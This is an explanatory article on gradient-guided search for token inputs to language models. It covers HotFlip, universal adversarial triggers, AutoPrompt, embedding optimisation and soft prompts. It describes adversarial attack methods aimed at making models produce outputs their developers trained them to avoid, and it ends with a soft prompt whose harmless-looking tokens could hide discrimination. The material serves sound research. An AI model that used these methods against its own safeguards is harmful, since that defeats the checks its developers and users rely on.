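# Optimising the discrete token inputs of language models

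## What a language model takes as input, and why it cannot be optimised like an image

Discrete input optimisation is the search for text that maximises or minimises some measurable quantity in a language model. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. The quantity can be the probability of a particular next word, or the activity of a single unit in the middle of the network. The search changes only the text, not the network's weights. Researchers run such searches mainly to find inputs that make a model misbehave, or to learn what its internal parts respond to.

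Gradient descent is the obvious method to try. It computes the slope of a loss (a number that is lower when the result is better) with respect to every adjustable quantity, changes each quantity slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Engineers train neural networks this way, and the same procedure works on the pixels of an input image, but it fails on text. The usual explanation, that text is discrete and therefore has no gradient, is only partly correct.

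### From a sentence to probabilities

Text must be converted to numbers before a neural network can process it. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, a pseudocode account of the architecture behind most current language models, use the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting it into characters gives a sequence of 36 items, and splitting it into words gives 7. Splitting into characters makes sequences very long, while splitting into words requires a huge list and leaves no way to represent a new word that isn't on it. Working systems therefore split text into common segments such as "cious", "ing" and "pre", keep frequent words like "is" whole, and include every single character so that they can represent any text. The entries on the resulting fixed list are called tokens, and the list is called the vocabulary. Each token has a whole-number index,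 so the sentence about the apple pie enters the model as a short sequence of integers.

The integers are only labels, so token 812 is no more closely related to token 813 than to token 40,000. The model first replaces each label with an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token (4,096 numbers is a common length). A table called the embedding matrix stores the embeddings, and training sets their values. The model adds a second vector to each embedding to mark the token's position in the sequence. Many layers of arithmetic then combine the vectors from all positions, and the last layer gives one score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Given the sentence up to "apple", a decent model should rank "pie" among the most probable next tokens. To generate text, the system picks a token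 using these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

Denamganaï and Subr (2026), in *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, point to two places in this chain where derivatives stop: the table lookup at the start and the choice of a token at the end. The second is often avoidable because a loss can use the probabilities before the system chooses a token, which leaves only the lookup. The loss is typically the negative logarithm of the wanted token's probability. For a longer target, one supplies the target's own tokens as input and adds up the terms for each token.

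### The lookup as a multiplication

A token index takes only whole values, so the derivative of the embedding with respect to it is undefined. There is no token 812.3 to compare with token 812. The embedding lookup can also be written as the product of a one-hot vector and the embedding matrix. The one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else, so the product is exactly that token's row of the matrix, which is its embedding. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) sets this out formally. In simplified notation, hᵢᵀE = Eᵢ, where hᵢ is the one-hot vector of token i and E is the matrix whose rows are the embeddings.

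Software normally uses the lookup, which skips the multiplications by zero. But the multiplication accepts any vector, including one with 0.9 in one place and 0.1 in another, so the loss has a slope with respect to every entry. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) gives the equivalence between the lookup and the multiplication as the reason gradient-guided token search is possible.

The next problem shows up in a toy case with a one-token input and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, each with an embedding of two numbers. The loss at embedding (x, y) is (x − 1)² + 9(y − 1)².

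| Token | One-hot vector | Embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (3, 1) | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 2) | 0 + 9 = 9 |

B is the best token. Suppose the search starts at A. The input gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to the input embedding) is (2(x − 1), 18(y − 1)), which is (−2, −18) at A. Moving against the gradient by 0.01 times its value lands on (0.02, 0.18), where the loss is about 7.0, down from 10. But (0.02, 0.18) is not a token. The closest token is still A, 0.18 away, and going back to it returns the loss to 10.

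Working with the one-hot vector instead does not solve the problem by itself. By the chain rule, the slope for token j is the dot product of Eⱼ with the gradient at the embedding. One backward pass, the standard procedure for computing the slopes of the loss with respect to the input, therefore gives a slope for every token in the vocabulary at every position. But a small step along those slopes produces a mixture, mostly A with some B and some C, that does not correspond to any text. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), a comparison of search methods, describes the problem more generally, noting that the gradient exists for the embedded input but continuous descent can settle at a minimum where there is no token. Two lines of work grew out of this problem. One uses the slopes to estimate the effect of replacing one token with another, and the other optimises the mixtures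 and converts them to tokens afterwards.

### Why rounding works for pixels

Digital images are discrete as well. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that they often store only 8 bits per pixel, which allows 256 levels and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. People who optimise images rarely worry about this. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) optimises adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier assign the wrong label. It treats each pixel as a real number between 0 and 1 during optimisation and rounds to the nearest level at the end. Rounding moves a pixel by at most half the gap between levels, about 0.2% of the range, which no viewer would notice. It slightly weakens the effect on the classifier, but a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time can restore that effect, and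 this search never failed in the paper's attacks.

Rounding does harm a finely tuned effect more than it harms the picture. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) tested 20 open-source tools for making adversarial images, comparing their success before and after the pixels were converted back to whole numbers. Fourteen tools lost success. For eight of them the gap exceeded 50%, and a success rate of 100% could fall to 10%. The problem is probably worst where the changes are tiny to begin with. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that rounding rarely mattered for a cruder method that shifts pixels by 10%, but did matter for its own much smaller changes. Even when rounding spoils the result, a search can try to repair it by moving pixels one level up or down, because the images it reaches are still valid.

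Tokens have no neighbours of that kind. The best measurement comes from Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose paper *LLaCO* is about designing models that generate text by removing noise from embeddings. They sampled 4,096 tokens from each of eight pretrained models and measured the cosine similarity between each token's embedding and those of the rest of the vocabulary. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In every model, over 94% of the pairs had a cosine similarity between −0.1 and 0.1. For a small step, only the closest token matters. The median cosine similarity between a token and its closest neighbour was 0.21 in Qwen3-8B and 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the highest median among the eight models was 0.48.

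Jia and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 before comparing, but taking the original lengths into account does not bring typical tokens close together. If two embeddings have a positive cosine c, the distance between them is at least √(1 − c²) times the first one's length, whatever the length of the second. That is 98% of the first one's length for c = 0.21 and 88% for c = 0.48, so a typical token is almost as far from its nearest neighbour as from the zero vector. A minority of tokens have closer neighbours. In Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct, the most crowded of the eight vocabularies, the 99th percentile of the closest cosine is 0.81, which still means a distance of at least 59% of the length.

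Closeness doesn't guarantee similar meaning either. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) examined GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors. The nearest neighbour of "east" was "west", and the five neighbours listed for "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Such vectors are derived from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in nearly identical contexts. Making a pixel one level brighter, by contrast, never turns it into its opposite. GloVe is older than the models that Jia and colleagues measured, and its entries are whole words, so the example illustrates a risk without showing how common it is today.

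The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) counts measuring the distance between two text inputs as a difficulty in its own right. Distance is straightforward to measure with pixels, but it isn't clear what to measure with two words or two sentences. The contrast with images recurs in neighbouring fields. *TIGER* (2026), on reconstructing training text from the gradients that participants share in joint training, observes that direct optimisation has worked especially well for images, whereas optimised text embeddings must first be mapped back to valid tokens.

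### How many inputs there are

The alternative to taking small steps is to try actual tokens, but there are usually too many combinations to test them all. With n positions and a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible inputs. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) use 12-token prompts in their experiments. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a prompt of that length has 50,000¹² possible sequences, or about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) describes brute force as impractical for anything longer than a single token, because modern vocabularies can exceed 100,000 entries. With a vocabulary of that size, two tokens already allow ten billion combinations.

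A smaller search replaces one token and keeps the other eleven fixed. There are 12 × 49,999 = 599,988 possible replacements, and computing the exact loss for each takes a forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output. The whole search yields a single replacement and must be repeated to find the next. It also misses any improvement that requires changing two tokens at once. Testing every pair of replacements would take about 165 billion forward passes.

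Thompson and colleagues, by comparison, test 256 candidates per step (32 variants for each of 8 prompts) for 300 steps. That makes 76,800 candidates in total, about an eighth as many as it would take to test every single-token swap in one prompt. A practical method can test only a tiny share of the possible swaps, so its success depends almost entirely on how it chooses them.

### The problem and its two uses

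Stated formally, the task is to find

x* = argmin L(x), over all x in 𝒱ⁿ,

where 𝒱 is the vocabulary, n is the number of positions, and L is the loss that the fixed model assigns to the token sequence x. Maximising a score s is the same problem with L = −s. Methods that use gradients add a requirement, which Thompson and colleagues state for their own: the score must be differentiable with respect to the one-hot vectors. Nothing in the formula makes the answer unique. Denamganaï and Subr expect many different prompts to produce the same output, so an excellent x* need not be the text that somebody originally typed.

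Scores that depend on the model's output are usually used for attacks, which search for an input that makes the model produce something its developers trained it to avoid. A harmless target poses the same kind of optimisation problem. For example, one of the scores that Thompson and colleagues maximise is the logit of "dog" minus the largest logit of any other token.

The other application is feature search, where the score is the activation of a feature. A feature is a neuron or direction inside the model whose activation researchers take as a sign of some property of the input. Thompson and colleagues consider the main difference between the two tasks to be whether the target is in the model's output or its interior, and they built their feature search by extending an attack method.

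Feature search is modelled on work with images. *Feature Visualization* (2017) starts from random noise and uses derivatives to adjust the picture gradually until a chosen neuron in an image classifier responds strongly. An alternative is to search a large collection of photographs for those that activate the neuron most. The advantage of optimising, according to the article, is that it separates what causes the response from what merely tends to accompany the cause in photographs. Without constraints, though, the optimiser fills the picture with fine-grained noise that activates the neuron but resembles nothing in the world. Much of the article covers remedies, such as penalising sharp variation between neighbouring pixels or shifting the image slightly at every step.

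Prompts that only maximise a feature come out as gibberish, which is the text counterpart of that noise. A feature search on a language model must therefore produce valid tokens, and they must be readable if a person is to learn anything from them. Cardoso and colleagues wrote that researchers had so far done little feature visualisation on language models, mostly because text is discrete.

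## 2017 to 2020: choosing token swaps by a linear estimate

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used the slopes from a backward pass to choose replacement tokens, so their search never left the list of valid tokens. They were attacking text classifiers, so they looked for swaps that would raise the loss. With the sign reversed, the same formula finds swaps that lower it.

### The estimate

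Let u be the embedding of the current token, v the embedding of a candidate replacement, and g the input gradient at u. Imagine sliding the embedding along the straight line from u to v. At the start of the line, the loss changes at a rate of (v − u) · g per full length of the line. If that rate held all the way, the total change would be

L(v) − L(u) ≈ (v − u) · g.

The right-hand side is the linear estimate, or first-order Taylor approximation. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote it with one-hot vectors. A swap changes the old token's entry from 1 to 0 and the new token's entry from 0 to 1, so the estimate is the slope for the new entry minus the slope for the old one. The two versions are identical by the chain rule.

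Once one forward and one backward pass have produced the gradient g for all positions, estimating the effect of each candidate swap takes only a dot product instead of a separate forward pass.

### HotFlip's search and results

The main classifier in *HotFlip* read text one character at a time, so its "tokens" were characters. To change several of them, the method uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number b of partly edited texts. At each step it computes fresh gradients for each text, estimates how every possible next change would affect the loss, and adds that estimate to the total for the changes already made. It then keeps the b texts with the best totals, which never include a measured loss. Making r changes takes on the order of b × r forward and backward passes, whereas an exact search would multiply that by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

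Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on AG News, a collection of news items in four categories. With a beam of 10 and a limit of 10% of characters changed, the search made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the items. With the confidence threshold lowered to 50%, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. A greedy search, which keeps only one text, did worse, especially at high confidence. The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy at naming the category fell from 87.49% to 85.71%. Because the estimate takes little compute, the researchers could also generate altered texts during training, which cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and slightly lowered the error on clean text.

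They had much less success with whole words. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes the right answer, so they required the two words to have the same part of speech and embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Under these and a few other restrictions, they found only 41 successful examples in a set of film-review sentences, or 2% of the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. The restrictions probably explain most of the low count. Even a cosine of 0.8 allows a large jump, since the distance between the two embeddings is then at least 60% of the original's length.

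### Where the slope misleads

The three-token example shows how the linear estimate can fail over a large jump. The search starts at A = (0, 0), where the loss is 10 and the gradient is (−2, −18).

| Swap | v − u | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | (3, 1) | −6 − 18 = −24 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| A to C | (1, 2) | −2 − 36 = −38 | 9 − 10 = −1 |

The estimate favours C, although B is much better. It is right that the loss initially falls faster towards C. A tenth of the way to C, the loss has fallen by 3.43, compared with 2.22 a tenth of the way to B. Halfway to C the loss is only 0.25, but there is no token at that point, and the loss climbs back to 9 over the second half of the line.

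For this loss, the error of the estimate is exactly (Δx)² + 9(Δy)², where Δx and Δy are the two components of the jump. The error is 18 for B and 37 for C, which is the full difference between the last two columns. Doubling the length of a jump doubles the estimated change but quadruples the error, so the estimate is reliable only for short jumps. The embedding measurements by Jia and colleagues showed that even the nearest neighbour of a typical token is far away.

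Repeating the procedure doesn't help here. At C the gradient is (0, 18), which gives an estimated change of −36 for going back to A and −18 for moving to B. The search therefore alternates between A and C and never reaches B. Starting at B would not help either. The gradient there is (4, 0), so the estimates for A and C are −12 and −8, and both swaps look like improvements even though both raise the loss. The estimate is always too optimistic in this example because the toy loss curves upwards everywhere. A language model's loss can curve either way, so the estimate can also miss good swaps.

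In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) gave the same reasons for the poor results of purely gradient-based attacks. They argued that the approximation uses very local information, while even synonyms can have embeddings that are not close. They added that common network units such as ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input, put kinks in the loss.

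Their experiments measured the problem by attacking a word-level classifier with three methods, each of which could replace up to 20% of the words with close paraphrases. One method relied on the linear estimate alone. Another tried replacements one word at a time and used the classifier's actual output to choose the best. Their own method used the size of the gradient at each position to pick five words to change, then ran the classifier on combinations of replacements for those words. The table gives the share of texts on which each attack succeeded.

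| Texts | Linear estimate only | Exact scores, one word at a time | Gradient picks positions, exact scores pick words |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The combined method also took between a fifth and just over a quarter of the time that the exact one-word search took. Its lead in success rate is probably somewhat inflated, because the classifier randomly switched off 5% of its units even when making predictions, and Lei and colleagues acknowledge that this noise can hide the effect of a single word. The exact one-word search still easily beat the pure estimate despite the noise, which makes the estimate's failure more striking.

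The linear estimate works better for swapping characters. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to imitate HotFlip's attacks on a classifier of abusive comments, and compared several versions of the search. Random changes needed 56.0 flips on average to alter the classifier's decision, while HotFlip needed 13.8 with a beam of 1 and 4.5 with a beam of 10, so the gradient is quite informative. Because the estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct", the paper also tested a version called HotFlip+, which uses gradients to discard most flips and then runs the classifier on many of the rest. It needed 3.2 flips, but used nearly four times as much computation per flip as HotFlip with a beam of 10.

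Roughly 15% of the comments mostly repeat the same profanities and so need many flips, which raises these averages considerably. On the other 85%, widening the beam from 1 to 10 only lowered the average from 2.24 flips to 2.16, while HotFlip+ needed 1.66. For these comments, checking candidates exactly reduced flips more than keeping a larger number of unchecked ones.

### One sequence for a whole dataset

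HotFlip alters one text at a time. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead looked for a short sequence that pushes a model towards a chosen prediction when added to any text in a dataset. They started from a neutral filler, such as "the" repeated, and replaced its tokens to lower the average loss over a batch of examples. They used the same linear estimate, with g now the average gradient over the batch. The current embedding u at a given position is the same for all candidates, so ranking them requires only the dot product of each candidate's embedding v with g. For every model in the study, scoring the entire vocabulary this way took less computation than a single forward pass.

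Adding three words to positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Adding one word cut it to 46%, and adding ten cut it to 13%.

The largest effects were in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding one word to the second sentence cut accuracy on the "follows" pairs from about 90% to under 2%. Each of the five best words had this effect on all three models tested, including one that the search had never used. Accuracy on contradictions fell much less, by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points.

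The collapse in accuracy is weaker evidence of the search's power than it seems. Wallace and colleagues also ranked words by how strongly they were associated with the "contradiction" label in the dataset, which requires counting but no gradients. Three of the top-ranked words lowered one model's accuracy on "follows" pairs to between 1.45% and 3.77%. The gradient search lowered the same model's accuracy only slightly further, to between 0.06% and 1.07%. The models had learned to rely on certain words, and almost any sensible search would have found some of them. Finding this reliance was useful, and part of the purpose, but the reliance made the optimisation problem easy.

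In an appendix, Wallace and colleagues describe a change that mattered more than the averaging. Instead of accepting the top-ranked token, they ran the model on each of the top 20 to 100 candidates at each position and kept those with the lowest actual loss on the current batch. They report that this greatly improved the results. Beam search made little or no difference for classification but helped a lot when the target was a system that answers questions about a passage. They also tried taking a small step in embedding space and moving to the nearest token, which converged more slowly than the linear estimate.

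In the toy example, testing just the top two candidates fixes the search. The estimate ranks C first and B second, but C's exact loss is 9 and B's is 4, so the search moves to B. It can stop there because A and C both have higher exact losses.

### AutoPrompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the same method in *AutoPrompt* to draw knowledge out of a model instead of making it fail. They worked with BERT and RoBERTa, which are masked language models, meaning they learn to fill in a blank in a text rather than continue it. A researcher can test such a model's knowledge by writing a prompt like "Obama was born in ___" and checking the most probable word. A wrong answer may only mean that the prompt was badly phrased, so the test gives a lower bound on the model's knowledge. AutoPrompt searches for better phrasing by adding a few tokens to the prompt, which are the same for every example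 of a task.

Each iteration takes one of these added tokens and goes through the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability on a batch of training examples.
2. Rank the whole vocabulary by the dot product with that gradient and keep the top k, where k was between 10 and 100 in the classification experiments.
3. Insert each of the k candidates in turn, run the model on a separate batch, and keep the one that makes the correct answers most probable.

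The first two steps together take about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass, and the third takes k forward passes. The separate batch helps avoid tokens that only suit the examples that produced the gradient. At the end of each iteration, the program evaluates the prompt on held-out data, and after the last iteration it returns the best prompt from the run. The gradient now only needs to place a good token in the top k, not first. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known method of this family, kept this use of the gradient in 2023.

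The cleanest test was fact retrieval on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions covering 41 relations, such as place of birth. With prompts written by people, the model ranked the right answer first 31.10% of the time. Jiang, Xu and colleagues had raised this to 34.10% in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) with the best single prompt per relation, found by mining and paraphrasing text, and to 39.6% by combining several prompts. AutoPrompt reached 43.34% with one prompt of seven added tokens per relation. Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and known answers from the added tokens to keep prompts from containing the answer. But they say that when the training data was unbalanced, the prompts often just made the majority answer more likely.

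In sentiment analysis, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film-review sentences correctly with an AutoPrompt prompt and 85.2% with a handwritten one. For BERT the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. Some of this improvement comes from the answer words rather than the token search. The handwritten prompt used one answer word for each sentiment, while AutoPrompt could add up the probabilities of several automatically chosen words. In a separate test, using three such words instead of one raised accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa. Changing the number of added tokens had little effect.

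On a balanced inference task with three possible answers, RoBERTa reached 69.3%, well above the 33.3% expected from guessing but below the 84.0% of a BERT model whose weights had been trained for the task. In relation extraction, the model reads a sentence stating a fact and then fills in the missing half of that fact. BERT scored 90.73%, compared with 57.95% for an older system trained for the task. When Shin and colleagues replaced the facts in the sentences with false ones, BERT dropped to 56.43% while the older system's score hardly changed, which shows that much of BERT's original score came from facts it had memorised rather than from reading the sentences.

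On two further datasets, for paraphrase and entailment, neither handwritten nor optimised prompts did much better than chance. Shin and colleagues rightly do not conclude that BERT lacks the relevant knowledge, since the prompt search may be at fault. They describe AutoPrompt as sometimes brittle and attribute this to greedy search over a very large discrete space.

### What theory guarantees

No method of this kind is guaranteed to find the best input in every case. Lei and colleagues studied the case where each position in a text has a short list of permitted replacements and the search may change at most m positions. They proved that finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the length of the text.

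The proof rewrites another hard problem, subset sum, as a search for the best text. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of numbers add up to exactly a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11, the answer is yes, because 3 and 8 add up to 11. In the proof, each number becomes a position in the text whose embedding is either that number or zero, and the loss is the squared distance between the sum of the embeddings and the target. An algorithm that always found the best text would therefore solve every subset-sum problem too. This loss is a smooth, convex function of the embeddings, so the hardness comes from the discrete choices, not from the complexity of the network. The theorem covers only the worst case, so inputs for actual language models may still be easier to optimise.

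Replacing the loss with its linear estimate makes the best set of swaps easy to find, because the estimated effect of several swaps is the sum of their separate effects. A search can pick the best replacement at each position independently, then keep the m positions with the largest gains. Lei and colleagues proved that this takes polynomial time. However, the estimate ignores interactions between the swaps.

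A greedy search with exact scores can do better if the problem has a property called submodularity, or diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the best score attainable by changing only the positions in a set S. The function f is submodular if, whenever S is contained in a larger set T and i is a position outside T,

f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T).

This means that freeing another position helps at least as much when few positions are already free as when many are. By a classic theorem, adding the best position at each step then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best attainable value. The guarantee doesn't cover a search that relies on slopes instead of the true values of f.

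Lei and colleagues proved that two kinds of network have this property. The first is a simplified convolutional network, which scans a text through short windows of words. The windows must not overlap, the final weights must not be negative, and the search must consider only replacements that raise every filter's output. The second is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The memory must be a single number, the weights on the memory and the output must be positive, and the activation function must be increasing and concave, which excludes ReLU.

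The transformers behind current language models meet neither set of conditions. Their attention layers let every position influence others, their internal states have thousands of dimensions, and their weights take both signs. This leaves open whether diminishing returns hold in a transformer, but language gives good reason to expect that they don't. Suppose we want to make "Liberty" the next word by changing the last two words of the input. Inserting only "Statue" or only "of" would probably help little, but inserting "Statue of" should help a great deal, so the second change is worth more after the first. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) makes a similar point about HotFlip with the example of a double negative, which a search that adds one change at a time would miss. Scoring single swaps exactly doesn't solve this problem, because the swaps in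 such a pair may not look worthwhile individually.

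## 2018 to 2023: optimised embeddings that match no token

Searches that swap tokens work with valid text at every step. The alternative is to let gradient descent move the input embeddings freely, then replace each one with the nearest token at the end. Rounding optimised pixels to valid values does almost no harm, but replacing embeddings with tokens can undo most of the optimisation's gains.

In the toy example, gradient descent with a small enough step moves from any starting point towards (1, 1), where the loss is 0. C is 1 away from that point, A is 1.41 away and B is 2 away, so rounding to the nearest token gives C and raises the loss to 9. The rise in loss when valid tokens replace a continuous solution is called the discretisation error. Some rise is unavoidable here because even the best token, B, has a loss of 4, but rounding misses B because it is the farthest of the three from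 the optimum. A search that started at A, with a loss of 10, would reach the continuous optimum but lower the loss by only 1 after rounding.

### Feature visualisation in text

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, made an early attempt to find text that activates a chosen neuron. They used a small model called Imaginet, trained on 566,435 image captions. Its two recurrent networks share a table of word embeddings. One predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the scene.

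Poerner and colleagues' baseline was corpus search, which runs the model on existing text and keeps the word sequence that activates the neuron most. Optimising the embeddings directly and then rounding them to the closest words did worse than corpus search. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to those words. They also tried optimising a weight for every word in the vocabulary and feeding the model the weighted mixture of embeddings. Without limits, the weights could become very large or negative. A softmax kept them positive and made them sum to 1, but they could still spread over many words. Neither version was competitive with corpus search.

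The version that worked used Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the logarithms of the weights and divides the result by a temperature before applying softmax. Without the noise, weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 stay the same at a temperature of 1, but become about 0.0001, 0.994 and 0.006 at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature gradually pushes the mixture towards a single word, which leaves little to round at the end. This method beat corpus search in both networks. One neuron in the next-word network predicted "race", and the best caption fragment for it, about a horse race, scored 9.45. The optimised sequence scored 13.32 and included words for both horses and motorcycles, revealing a second meaning that was absent from the best caption.

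Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied the same technique to BERT with much less success. They ruled out free embeddings because the result can be far from any token's embedding. Each search started from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the target neuron. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but other runs did not reliably even recover their starting activation. Changing a single word worked more often than changing the whole sentence, but it also failed sometimes.

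Bäuerle and Wexler traced some of these failures by testing every word in the vocabulary at one position. In one case "hands" activated the neuron most, but the mixture gave it very little weight. By the end of the run only three word fragments remained as options, and none of them activated the neuron much. In another case the best word was "for", but none of the closest neighbours they displayed was among the thirty most activating words. Gradient descent has little to follow towards a token when the embeddings near it do not have a similar effect.

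They had better results when they saved a whole layer's activations for a known sentence and searched for an input that reproduced them. The search recovered the sentence more completely from early layers than from late ones, where it sometimes found related words such as "venues" for "sites". One reason this is easier than maximising a neuron's activation is that the original sentence reproduces its own activations exactly, so at least one optimum is made of tokens. A neuron's activation may be highest at embeddings that match no text.

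Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured how far that value can exceed what real text produces. They optimised a weight for each of BERT's 30,522 token embeddings, with no limits on the weights' size or sign. A weighted sum of that many embeddings can be practically any vector of 768 numbers, so this amounts to optimising an embedding freely. They sampled 924 neurons across BERT's 12 layers and optimised a one-token input for each, then found the best real word for each neuron by trying them all.

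The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best words. The optimised vectors were only 1.29 times as long as those of the best words, so length does not explain the 33-fold difference. The average cosine similarity between an optimised vector and its closest word was 0.124. "Sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit", and about half the vocabulary falls between 0.1 and 0.2. For 99.7% of the neurons, rounding the optimised input to the closest word did not give the word that activated the neuron most, even though the input had only one position and the vocabulary was small enough to search completely.

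Rounding worked much better for groups of neurons. For each of 100 target words, Baeumel and colleagues found the neurons that the word activated most strongly, relative to each neuron's highest activation on any word. They then optimised an input for that group's average activation.

| Neurons in the group | Closest word is the target word | Optimised input's activation relative to the target word's |
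|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 8.3 times |
| 100 | 48% | 2.8 times |
| 250 | 67% | 1.9 times |
| 450 | 65% | 1.7 times |

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes words in clusters of roughly 250 to 450 neurons. They acknowledge that selecting neurons by their response to the word may seem circular. A simpler reading is that a group this large specifies much of the word's activation pattern, so the task resembles Bäuerle and Wexler's reconstructions. Either way, rounding recovers a token better when the objective more closely specifies the activations that token produces.

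### Soft prompts

Free embeddings are much more useful when nobody needs to convert them to text. One example is the soft prompt, a sequence of optimised input embeddings that need not match any tokens. *GPT Understands, Too* (2021) proposed one way to train soft prompts, with the aim of finding better prompts than the vocabulary can express.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, tested the idea on T5, a family of Google language models with up to 11 billion weights. They placed 100 trainable vectors before the embedded input and kept the model's weights fixed. They trained a separate set of vectors for each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, by running gradient descent on labelled examples for 30,000 steps.

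For small models, soft prompts did worse than training all the weights. The gap shrank with size and closed at 11 billion weights, although the prompt had over 20,000 times fewer trainable numbers than the model. At that size, even a single vector gave strong results. A soft prompt on T5-Large also beat GPT-3, a model over 220 times its size that was given a text prompt with a few examples. This comparison favours soft prompts because they were trained on the full labelled datasets, but it still shows how much a few input vectors can change a frozen model's behaviour.

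Lester and colleagues then found the tokens with the highest cosine similarity to each trained vector. The five nearest tokens were often close in meaning, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors did not have such neighbours. When the vectors were trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, about 20% of which concerned nature or science, words like "science" and "technology" were common among the neighbours. The neighbours also included the names of the answer classes, even when training had started from random vectors.

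These soft prompts therefore stayed closer to the vocabulary than Baeumel's vectors did, probably in part because the best-performing runs started from embeddings of real words, especially class names, which often remained among the nearest tokens. But the sequences as a whole were hardly interpretable, and in long prompts several vectors often had the same nearest token. A vector can resemble a group of related words even if none of them has the same effect.

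### A working prompt next to any text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether the nearest tokens reveal what a soft prompt does. They chose a text that had nothing to do with a task and tried to train a soft prompt that solved the task while still rounding to that text. The objective was

L(p) + γ · (1/n) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − tᵢ‖²,

where L is the task loss, pᵢ is the soft prompt's vector at position i, tᵢ is the embedding of the text's token there, and n is the number of positions. The constant γ sets how strongly the second term pulls the prompt towards the text. They used γ = 0.01 for the main results and γ = 0 for unconstrained prompts of the same length. Both kinds of prompt started at the text's own embeddings.

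The model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights. The 62 texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. Khashabi and colleagues trained three prompts for each text and task, then rounded every vector and measured how many words the result shared with the chosen text.

| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Word overlap with the irrelevant text |
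|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question asks for | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94% usually means that one word differs. One soft prompt for classifying film reviews into five classes rounded exactly to a line of code that keeps a number within a range, and it reached 50.5% accuracy. Pulling the prompts towards accurate descriptions of the task gave no advantage over pulling them towards other text, as the average relative loss of accuracy was about 1.5% in both cases.

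This worked less well with very short prompts. With four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60%, while prompts of 14 or more tokens could match the text almost perfectly with little loss of accuracy. Larger models lost less accuracy. On two-class film reviews, the relative loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

The experiment shows that good soft prompts exist near every text Khashabi and colleagues tried. It doesn't show where a soft prompt ends up in ordinary training, because the starting point and the penalty both favoured the chosen text. Still, the result makes the nearest tokens poor evidence of what a prompt does. The researchers give the example of a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The prompt could discriminate against a minority group even if its nearest tokens formed a harmless description.

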